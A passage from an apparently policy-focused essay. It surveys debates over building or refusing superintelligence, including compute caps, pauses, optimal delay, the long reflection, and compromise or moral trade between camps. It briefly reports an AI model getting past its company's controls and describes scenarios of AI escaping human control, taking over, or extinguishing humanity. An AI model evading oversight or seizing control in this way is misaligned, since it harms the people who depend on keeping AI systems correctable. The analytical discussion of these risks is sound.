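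De Garis thought Cosmists and Terrans could never compromise, because their values are too far apart. For Cosmists, building artilects would be almost a religion, the next step in evolution. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he wrote that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, a scale on which the fate of eight billion people hardly counts. Terrans fear that artilects would see humanity as a pest and exterminate it. They can't leave Cosmists to take this risk, because a hostile artilect would kill Terrans too. De Garis therefore expected Terrans to accept killing millions of Cosmists to save billions of other people.

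Timing would make the conflict worse, because the Terrans' best chance of winning would be before artilects existed. They would have to strike first, and the Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. Suppose the Terrans have a 60% chance of winning a war today but would have only a 5% chance once artilects exist. The Cosmists could promise to share power equally forever, but the Terrans would have no reason to expect them to keep that promise once artilects made them stronger. War could start even if both sides preferred the compromise.

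The Cyborgs hope to prevent the war by turning everyone into artilects, but de Garis thought they would hasten it. He estimated that the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second and that a hand-held artilect could process 10⁴⁰. If someone attached one to their brain, the brain would do about a trillionth of a trillionth of the processing. Terrans would see little difference between such a person and a machine, so they would treat Cyborgs as Cosmists. As more Cyborgs appeared in daily life, Terrans would become more alarmed and strike sooner.

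Parts of this argument are weak. At the end of his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. The result was typically between 60/40 and 40/60, which he took as a sign that the dispute would be especially bitter. But he also noticed that most people, including him, felt torn, and people who feel torn seem unlikely to kill for one side. The vote also left out the option of building artilects only once they are known to be safe. About a third of respondents chose a similar option in the 2025 American poll on superhuman AI.

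De Garis predicted billions of deaths by extending a graph of past wars, from about a million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War. No war in the eighty years since has come close to the Second World War's death toll. He also says the Terrans would plan to seize a world government in a coup and then start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. This plan is odd, because a movement that controlled a world government could ban artilects and guard the factories that made the parts without killing millions of people.

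His point about timing is stronger, and others have since applied it to states. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that a government that sees a rival close to building AGI has a reason to attack before it is too late. The chapter lists four ways a race can end:

1. An agreement or an outside force stops it.
2. One side wins and stops the others.
3. The racers destroy one another's ability to continue.
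4. Several of them build superintelligence at about the same time.

It expects the fourth to end in war or with AI in control, and recommends the first.

In 2001, de Garis did not want to stop work on brainlike computers. He thought they would be too useful to suppress for the next thirty years or so, because they could clean houses, teach children and create great wealth. So although he saw no way to avoid the war, he favoured an intermediate path for the time being. Others have proposed more detailed intermediate paths.

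### Limiting what AI can do

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that humanity stop short of AGI and build "Tool AI" instead. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the worst dangers come from systems strong in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A system that answered hard questions on any subject but never acted on its own would be general and intelligent but not autonomous.

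Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without negligence, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers of systems that clearly lacked one of the properties would face ordinary liability. Governments would also cap computation, initially at 10²⁷ operations in total for any model and 10²⁰ operations a second while it runs. No developer had reached the first limit at the time.

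Inspectors could check these caps fairly easily. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Each chip could contain a secret key for signing messages. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that returns a signed reply within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of whoever sent the request. A chip could also stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence.

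The limits might partly enforce themselves. If the United States and China each conclude that nobody could control a superintelligence, neither will gain by building one in secret. Aguirre points out that armies have not created genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could and nobody is stopping them. Alarming incidents might also lead governments to tighten the rules whenever developers came too close to the limit, just as the urn with the 1 − *x* rule returns to half and half.

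But a fixed cap would become weaker over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI followed the same trend, after five years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what had taken nearly 10²⁹. To keep capabilities at the same level, governments would have to lower the cap to about 10²⁵ by then, which is less than GPT-4 probably used, and to about 10²³ after ten years. Because hardware also gets cheaper, a rule that at first affected only giant data centres would eventually affect ordinary businesses. Governments would have to either allow more capable AI or monitor many more computers, so this path could lead towards either extreme.

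Autonomy is harder to check than computation. Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A short program can pass an AI's suggestions to other software, return the results and prompt the AI for the next step. A meter on the chip would count the operations but would not show whether a person was making the decisions.

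People could also lose control to AI that only gives advice. *Keep the Future Human* imagines a chief executive whose AI is right again and again, until the executive does little more than click "yes, go ahead". The essay presents this as a danger of AGI, but a tool that gave equally good advice could have the same effect.

In *Engineering the future*, from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre answers "a clear…maybe" to the question of whether people could manage powerful tools. He thinks they probably could if the tools stayed comparable to the most advanced AI of early 2025, but companies have since released much stronger systems. He would also require developers of autonomous systems to state the probability of a failure and justify the figure. Programmers can already prove simple safety properties of some short programs, but nobody can yet do this for a large AI model.

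Aguirre wants these limits to be temporary. He thinks humanity might later build AGI that it can control, or even decide to let machines run the world, but only after a global discussion. He argues that almost everyone will still get the benefits eventually if humanity waits, whereas a rushed mistake could kill everyone.

Other supporters of Tool AI seem to see it as temporary too. Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, interviewed experts for its AI Pathways project and wrote two scenarios for 2035. Nearly all the experts preferred the Tool AI scenario, at least for the near term. This surprised a reader who had surveyed users of the Effective Altruism Forum and found that only one of 39 favoured banning AI agents. Someone from the project replied that people saw Tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", and might have reacted very differently if it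 had meant being "locked in forever".

The project's other scenario is about d/acc, a term coined by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration. In it, society becomes well enough protected to cope with dangerous technology. For example, neighbourhoods have power grids that can disconnect from the national grid when it fails, and local farms and seed cooperatives back up the food supply.

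This path needs less enforcement, because a town benefits from its own defences whatever other towns do. But it works only if defence stays ahead of attack, which nobody can check in advance for weapons that AI has yet to invent. It also doesn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, so the defences would eventually have to work against one. The defences would also be expensive. The same reader pointed out that batteries able to store several days' electricity still cost far too much, and in the scenario, rich communities would be better protected than poor ones.

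A Future of Life Institute podcast discussed combining Tool AI with d/acc. That would be difficult for the most powerful models, because supporters of d/acc want to spread capabilities widely, while Aguirre wants strict limits on which models developers release. His reason is that anyone with a copy of a model can usually remove its safeguards.

### Merging people with machines

De Garis thought merging would fail because Terrans would reject it, but it might fail even if everyone accepted it. Its appeal is that people who became part of superintelligent machines would not need to control them. Elon Musk has given a similar reason for founding Neuralink, which makes brain implants. So far, such implants mainly help a small number of disabled people communicate and use computers. For merging to work, brain technology would have to catch up with AI, or AI developers would have to wait for it.

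If merging with AI worked, people's wish to remain themselves might keep the arrangement stable. They could accept new abilities but refuse any change that took control away from their own brain.

Competition would make this hard. Suppose an enhanced person's decision takes nine minutes in the machine part and one minute in the brain. If the machine part becomes a thousand times faster, the decision still takes just over a minute, but a rival that leaves out the brain can decide in about half a second. Wherever speed matters, enhanced people would be under pressure to leave more decisions to the machine part, until they differed little from an AI. If only soldiers or rich people could get the technology, everyone else might demand a ban.

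It would also be hard to verify that a merged person was still in charge. A company that could update the machine part remotely might be able to change what its customers wanted, and those customers might sincerely report that nothing was wrong.

Another possibility is to improve people biologically before building superintelligence. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI with no end date, but Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and that they suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help. *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly argues that a pause is not enough, because people themselves "aren't safe" and can't reliably build or oversee powerful AI. If even the best-known supporters of a ban want superintelligence in the end, their position is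 closer to a very long delay than to permanent refusal.

### Delaying for months or years

To succeed, a delay has to last long enough for people to use the time well, and then end. The company pauses of 2026 lasted only days or weeks, because a company that stops alone risks losing its position to competitors. Governments might manage longer delays.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could slow down together. MacAskill, who wrote it, thinks neither government would want an economy that doubled every six months, because people already in power have little reason to gamble on a new world order. Each country could pledge to limit how many power stations it builds each year, and keep the pledge as long as the other did.

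The two developers in the earlier examples value a mutual pause at 3, racing against a paused rival at 4 and racing against each other at 1. If they choose only once, each is tempted to race. If they instead choose every month and respond to any cheating by racing from then on, a cheater gains one point in the first month and loses two in every later month. Each does better by keeping to the pause as long as the chance of another month is always above one in three. If cheating takes five months to discover, the chance has to be above about 80%.

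The threat works only if it can still be carried out later. During an intelligence explosion, a few months of secret progress might give one side a permanent advantage. MacAskill gives the temptation to seek that advantage as one reason for pessimism. Another is that governments would struggle to enforce limits on software, because better algorithms, unlike new power stations, can't be seen by satellite.

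MacAskill also recommends giving major new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, so that each generation could decide for itself. Countries created the satellite organisation Intelsat under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The short commitment made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. Since AI could cause a great deal of change in a few months, a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years.

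Putting an expiry date on a ban helps whoever is strongest when the ban ends. If one country had a superintelligence by then, the others would have little to bargain with. Governments could also keep renewing the ban until it was permanent in practice.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom estimates the best length for a delay, counting only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive today will otherwise die. He assumes people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by curing ageing. If the only choice is now or never, building superintelligence increases life expectancy unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

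People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the initial risk of catastrophe, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). The death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ (1/1,400 a year). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. For some typical values, it gives these waits:

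| Initial risk | Risk falls by 2% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

With an initial risk of 50%, the longest wait is in the middle column. The wait is shorter when safety research is very slow, because ordinary deaths during the wait outweigh the benefit of the research, and when it is very fast, because the research soon removes most of the risk.

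Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

This advice depends heavily on leaving out future generations, which Bostrom says he does only to keep the analysis manageable. If their existence matters too, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify decades of delay. The advice also depends on how soon medicine can slow ageing without superintelligence. If people knew that death rates would fall by 90% five years from now, they could expect about as many deaths during a fifty-year wait as in nine and a half years at present rates (5 + 0.1 × 45). Bostrom acknowledges that such a breakthrough could make a much longer delay worthwhile,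 but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

He also discusses who might impose a pause. A leading company could stop until its rivals caught up. This pause would end by itself, but at present it could last only a few months. A government could impose a longer one, though it might exempt its armed forces and so push AI research into the military. An international ban with strict inspections would be the hardest to evade, but also the most likely to become permanent, since research could not continue anywhere else.

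A pause could become permanent even if nobody wanted that. Old and sick people gain most from an early launch, while healthy people have more time to wait. If the people in charge are always fairly healthy, they and their successors may keep choosing to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one power or international body controlled the timing.

### Delaying for centuries

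The longest proposed delay is the long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would consider what a good society would be. Ord has suggested that it could last centuries or more, and MacAskill once said perhaps a million years. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a research agenda that suggests tens of thousands of years and gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that could wait.

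Hanson's main objection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) is that a power able to enforce the long reflection could itself lock in humanity's values. Enforcing it would mean watching every group that might try to settle the galaxy, since one group leaving would end the wait for everyone.

The longer the reflection lasts, the stronger the power must be. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, the reflection needs a yearly risk of failure below about 1 in 950. That limit falls to 1 in 95,000 for ten thousand years and 1 in 9.5 million for a million years. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has not met even the first standard, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested weapons since it came into force in 1970.

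One reply is that the rules could forbid very few actions. People could trade, argue, invent and change their governments as long as nobody settled another star system. This would leave much more freedom than a general ban on change. But inspectors would still have to detect small probes, and superintelligence might allow other irreversible acts that are harder to detect.

Defenders can also point out that people lived for tens of thousands of years with little technological change and no world government. However, nobody had to prevent Stone Age people from building advanced technology, because they didn't know how.

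The disagreement is partly about values. Hanson cares less than most supporters of the long reflection about keeping the distant future good by present standards, so he sees less reason to risk central control. Someone who cares more about this might reasonably be more willing to take that risk, but it would be just as large.

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a broader goal that he calls "viatopia", a society well placed to become close to ideal, even if nobody yet knows what the ideal would look like. A viatopia could already have superintelligence, so it would not require everyone to wait to build it.

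Whether a society counts as a viatopia depends on where it is heading, which nobody can inspect. In a comment, Charbel Raphael proposes principles that would be easier to check. Under them, organisations building superintelligence would promise to distribute power, avoid irreversible lock-in and keep their systems reversible. Charbel Raphael adds that the hard part would be agreeing on shared values, which usually emerge from history rather than design.

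A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted there would be enough public will to slow down before irreversible changes began. Another suggested that society should perhaps stay in viatopia forever and treat every answer about how to live as provisional. But then the ban on permanent decisions would have to be permanent, and society would need institutions strong enough to enforce it.

### Are the two poles a mistake?

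In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned the assumption, shared by the debate so far, that people might soon have to build or refuse superintelligence. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. A company can release a model in a day, but other companies then have to turn it into useful products, and hospitals and factories have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them.

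If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the middle position may not need a treaty, because slow adoption and ordinary safety rules will keep it stable. They expect many people's jobs to consist of supervising AI, with the help of audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can have AI, because they think restriction would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

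"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the same month, describes nearly the opposite. In it, AI takes over AI research, and superintelligence soon follows. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which a small committee controls the AI.

Late in 2025, the two groups published an essay on where they agreed. They accepted that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved the alignment problem, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagreed, mainly about how soon strong AGI might arrive and how fast it would change the world. So even Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the middle position depends partly on strong AGI not arriving soon.

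AI has become much more capable since then, but this alone doesn't refute them, because they expected AI's abilities to improve faster than people could use them. One of their more testable predictions was that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the British experiments of 2026, AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did. This counts somewhat against the prediction, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice that donors may not regret.

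The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that ordinary safeguards can fail against large numbers of capable agents. But after an OpenAI model got past the company's controls in September, OpenAI found and repaired the flaws, as companies do after other security failures. It is too early to say whether such repairs will keep up with more capable systems.

The most important evidence would come from inside the AI companies. A hospital may need twenty years to reorganise around AI, but a developer can use a new model in its own research almost as soon as training ends. If this speeds up research enough, slow adoption everywhere else will not prevent superintelligence. Anthropic took this possibility seriously enough to promise to wait 14 days before using new frontier models in its own research. However, AI research also needs experiments, which take time and computing power however clever the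 researcher is. If those limits are severe, the middle position could last for decades without any agreement to protect it. It might still be temporary, since electricity also spread slowly but eventually reached nearly every factory.

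## Can camps that never agree share the future?

Under tool AI, a long delay or a merger with machines, everyone would live in one kind of future. A compromise could give different groups different futures, so each group would get part of what it wants without anyone having to win the argument about what a good future is.

Compromise would matter less if everyone were going to agree eventually. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of readers of early drafts were optimistic about this. Those readers thought that even a world dictator, under the right conditions, would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable, coming to care about it and bringing it about, which MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt.

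### Why more thought might not bring agreement

People with very different values agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. Some might then want to fill the universe with blissful machines, which others would consider a waste.

Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pushed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

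Reflection could even drive people apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot and are bound to be close together. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress is more encouraging, but one of its causes may not last. Slavery and discrimination declined partly because the victims protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Developers could also design digital minds that never complain, however badly people treat them.

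Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and show people what they would believe after millions of years of thought, but people might not care. For example, someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that endless ethical reflection would leave them no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and buy the present anyway. Great wealth might make people more generous, because they would run out of things to buy for themselves. But billionaires currently give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

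Agreement also faces a philosophical difficulty. If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If no such facts exist, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best.

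These arguments against complete agreement are convincing. Whether we need it depends on Forethought's earlier claim that only a narrow range of futures is close to the best. Someone whose values are easier to satisfy could be content with rough agreement.

### Trading across a moral divide

People who disagree about morality can still make deals that both sides think improve the world. Ord named this kind of exchange in *Moral Trade*. In an example from Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), a campaigner for open-source software gives up meat for a year, and in return a vegetarian gives up proprietary software. Neither minds the sacrifice much, and each cares a lot about the change the other makes.

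Larger deals of this kind already exist. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 similar deals have followed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a much bigger compromise. Most people might want something like the common-sense utopia, while a small minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. This could work even if only perhaps one person in a million cared about doing the most good and had the right idea of what that was.

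Together, the essay's arguments about convergence, self-interest and trade made MacAskill more optimistic. In his 2022 book, he expected humanity, if it survived, to achieve less than 1% of what it could. He moved closer to 10% after encountering some of these arguments, then settled on 5% to 10% after analysing them in more depth.

Trade works best between groups that want different places, want things at different times or feel differently about risk. It can also work if the same resources can serve both groups. For example, if one group values bliss and the other values wisdom, they can create beings that have both. Trade works badly between groups that each want to put every available galaxy to a different ideal use. Having similar values can make trade harder. Two people who care most about worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an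 environmentalist.

People may also refuse deals that would benefit them. Before the 2024 election, Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans on moral trades. In one such trade, a Democrat and a Republican who planned to give money to their own sides would both give it to a neutral cause instead, such as an animal shelter. Large majorities seemed open to moral trades, though fewer accepted them over abortion than over party politics. People with stronger views were less willing, and the most common practical worry was that the other side would not keep its word. The paper is an early draft, but if the pattern holds for AI, the people whose agreement matters most will be the least willing to make a deal.

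### Threats and rulers

A world that allows bargaining may also allow extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, which leaves him worse off whether or not he pays.

Even rare threats could do enormous damage if people carry them out. Suppose 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats, and each unit does 100 times as much harm as a unit used elsewhere does good. The harm (1 × 100) would then slightly outweigh the good (99 × 1). MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they haven't studied threats in depth, and say there is little public writing on the subject, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. They also doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

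Concentrated power blocks trade in a simpler way, because people without power have nothing to trade. If one person in a thousand holds the best moral view, ten rulers picked at random have about a 1% chance of including someone who holds it, while ten thousand would almost certainly include one. Majority voting can also block trade, since a majority may ban something it mildly dislikes even if a minority values it above everything else.

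A bargain may also be easier to reach early. People today might settle for comfort and safety, and leave distant galaxies to anyone who wanted them. Once they were immensely rich, they might want galaxies as well. This reason to bargain early conflicts with the case for a long reflection.

### Dividing resources and dividing danger

A hypothetical example shows when a division can satisfy both sides. Camp A values Earth at 90 and the rest of space at 10, while Camp B values Earth at 1 and the rest of space at 99. They can hold an even lottery for everything, or give Earth to A and the rest of space to B. The last column shows what changes if A also counts B's expansion into space as a loss of 100, perhaps because it expects B's machines to return and take Earth.

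| Outcome | Value to B | Value to A | Value to A if it fears B's expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B takes everything | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Even lottery | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A gets Earth, B gets space | 99 | 90 | −10 |

Without the fear, both camps strongly prefer the division. The fear reduces what A gets from the division to 90 − 100 = −10. A gets an average of 0 from the lottery, so it refuses to divide, even though the division would give it the whole of Earth.

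B can divide resources with A, for example by giving it Earth, but B can't keep the danger of building superintelligence to itself. A superintelligence that escaped human control would kill the people who had opposed building it along with those who had built it, which is why de Garis thought Terrans could never leave Cosmists alone. So the camps might be able to compromise over what to do after superintelligence, but not over whether to build it.

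That conclusion depends on several details of the example:

- **The size of the danger:** if safeguards cut A's loss from 100 to 60, the division gives A 30 and the lottery gives it 20, so A accepts the division. It does so whenever the loss is below 80.
- **Whether the danger grows gradually:** if A's loss is proportional to B's share of space, B could take 70% and leave A the rest along with Earth. A would get 23 and B about 69, and both would do better than in the lottery. But if B's first ship brings the whole danger, no share is small enough for A to accept.
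- **The balance of power:** if A has only a 40% chance of winning the lottery, the lottery is worth −20 to it. A would then accept the division, even though it still considers the result bad.

The debate over whether to build superintelligence can also become one about how much risk to accept. Suppose a cautious camp values the present world at 90, a good future with superintelligence at 95 and extinction at 0. It would accept an extinction risk of up to about 5%. An ambitious camp that values the same outcomes at 20, 100 and 0 would accept up to 80%. The two camps could agree to wait until the risk was below 5%, much as about a third of Americans in the 2025 poll wanted to wait for proof of safety. The ambitious camp could also offer the cautious camp a larger share of the benefits. But even if that made the good future worth 100 to the cautious camp, that camp's limit would rise only to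 10%.

Such a deal would require both camps to trust the same estimate of the risk, but even experts' estimates currently differ enormously. The deal would also leave out anyone who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence, however safe it is.

People might find it easier to compromise over timing. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion with Moorhouse, one participant argued for pausing AI now to gain time for moral and strategic questions. Another replied that an international pause in two years could be perhaps ten times as useful, because AI could by then help answer those questions. But the second participant also thought an imminent pause would be better than the current situation, and worried that arguing over the date might prevent any pause at all. The exchange is encouraging, but both people already wanted a pause, so it doesn't show that supporters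 and opponents of a pause could reach a deal.

Building superintelligence safely would not make everything divisible either. Pelc points out that moral preferences, unlike tastes in food, are about what other people do. If B fills its galaxies with digital slaves, A may object just as strongly from a billion light years away. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that people who care about digital minds could pay others to treat those minds well, which seems plausible as long as good treatment is cheap.

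People also disagree about who should inherit the future. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse contrasts the "humanity forever" view, that great futures remain recognisably human, with the view that humanity should make way for worthy successors. Both sides want to avoid an obvious catastrophe, and he thinks they might be able to trade afterwards. But someone who considers the end of human control a catastrophe in itself would want firm guarantees first.

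### Who would enforce the deal?

The 2026 survey *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts proposals for a good future into five overlapping clusters: cooperation through abundance, liberal pluralism, bargains between humans and AI, temporary states such as viatopia, and the use of AI to work out what people would want on reflection. It treats the clusters as options that people can combine. For example, humanity could make a bargain with AI systems and then govern its own share by liberal rules.

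The idea that abundance makes people cooperate comes partly from the engineer Eric Drexler. In a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He returned to the question in a 2024 essay with the same title. A "Paretotopian" outcome leaves almost everyone better off than today and almost nobody worse off.

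His argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose two powers each have half of the world's resources and can either share future growth equally or try to seize 90% of the new total. If an attempt fails, the aggressor is left with what it has today. The table shows the highest chance of failure at which an attempt is still worthwhile.

| How the power values resources | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
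|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is worth the same | 59% | 8% |
| Each extra unit is worth the same | 71% | 44% |

If each doubling of resources is worth the same, huge growth makes aggression a bad bet unless it is almost certain to succeed. Drexler thinks real people would be even more cautious, because someone with $100,000 would care much more about doubling it than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. But a power that wants as many galaxies as possible would still gamble at fairly poor odds.

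In a Paretotopia, each power would keep to the deal mostly out of self-interest, because it would have so much to lose, provided it understood this before the growth began. Each would also need defences strong enough to deter an attack. Drexler believes that unequal powers could all be secure, but he leaves the full argument for elsewhere. He also admits that abundance does less to satisfy people who want high status, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

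Liberal pluralism would let each community live by its own values, as long as it did not force them on anyone else. Its main protection is the right of exit, which stops a community from trapping people in its idea of utopia. *Mapping Positive Visions* favours this approach because a mistake by one community would be easier to correct than one imposed on the whole universe.

However, someone has to stop powerful communities from preventing their members from leaving. The enforcer could be a court system, a treaty organisation or an AI, but it would need more power than any community, and nobody could opt out of its authority. Even then, a community could create digital minds that never want to leave, however bad their lives are. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to decide what kinds of minds people may create, which is a lot of power for a body meant to protect freedom. The right to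 leave is also less useful if the nearest alternative takes thousands of years to reach and may have changed completely by the time anyone arrives.

The survey describes a "cosmic bargain" in which humans accept a limited part of the universe and leave the rest to AI systems that could have taken everything. Before release, humans could bargain by refusing to release the AI. Afterwards, no human court could make the AI keep its word, but it might do so to show other powers that it is trustworthy, or because it would give up so little. The survey also notes that if people could read an AI's mind well enough to know that it would honour the bargain, they could probably build an AI that shared their values, which would make the bargain unnecessary.

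A bargain could also give AI systems the limited share, perhaps in return for their cooperation while humans are still in charge. Humans would then be the ones who could break the promise, so AI systems would have good reason to doubt it unless laws gave them property they could defend in court.

*Stratified Utopia* applies the division of Earth and space in more detail. Life near Earth would stay familiar, and regions further out would serve stranger and more demanding values. People with each kind of values might get 99% of what they want. The essay gives this only about a 5% chance of happening, partly because people with modest wants may still end up competing for distant resources. For example, an AI told to make as much money as possible might go after distant galaxies, even if the person who told it to had never cared about them.

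Several mechanisms could enforce this division, including binding contracts and defence-dominance, where a region is easier to defend than to attack. If attack turned out to be easier, the borders would not hold against anyone who wanted to change them.

### Before the deal can hold

According to *Mapping Positive Visions*, most of these visions describe a desirable future without explaining how the world would reach it. The most dangerous period comes before any of them is in place, when AI is advancing quickly, the means of cooperation are incomplete and anyone might still seize power. Abundance gives rivals a reason to share, but expecting it could also lead them to compete for the best position before it arrives.

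In the example of camps A and B, both would prefer to agree on a division before they know who will win. After a lottery, though, the winner could break the agreement and keep everything. B would lose only 1 point by keeping its promise, and A would lose 10, so a modest penalty or a little honesty might be enough to make the winner keep it. Two powers that both wanted every galaxy would need a much stronger guarantee.

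MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make much stronger guarantees possible, such as ironclad treaties enforced by AGI. But the camps that disagree about building it have to settle that dispute without its help, using ordinary treaties, inspectors and reputations. Moorhouse, who now works on a research programme about space, says in the discussion thread that he doesn't expect binding international treaties about space to hold and thinks expansion beyond Earth could happen within decades.
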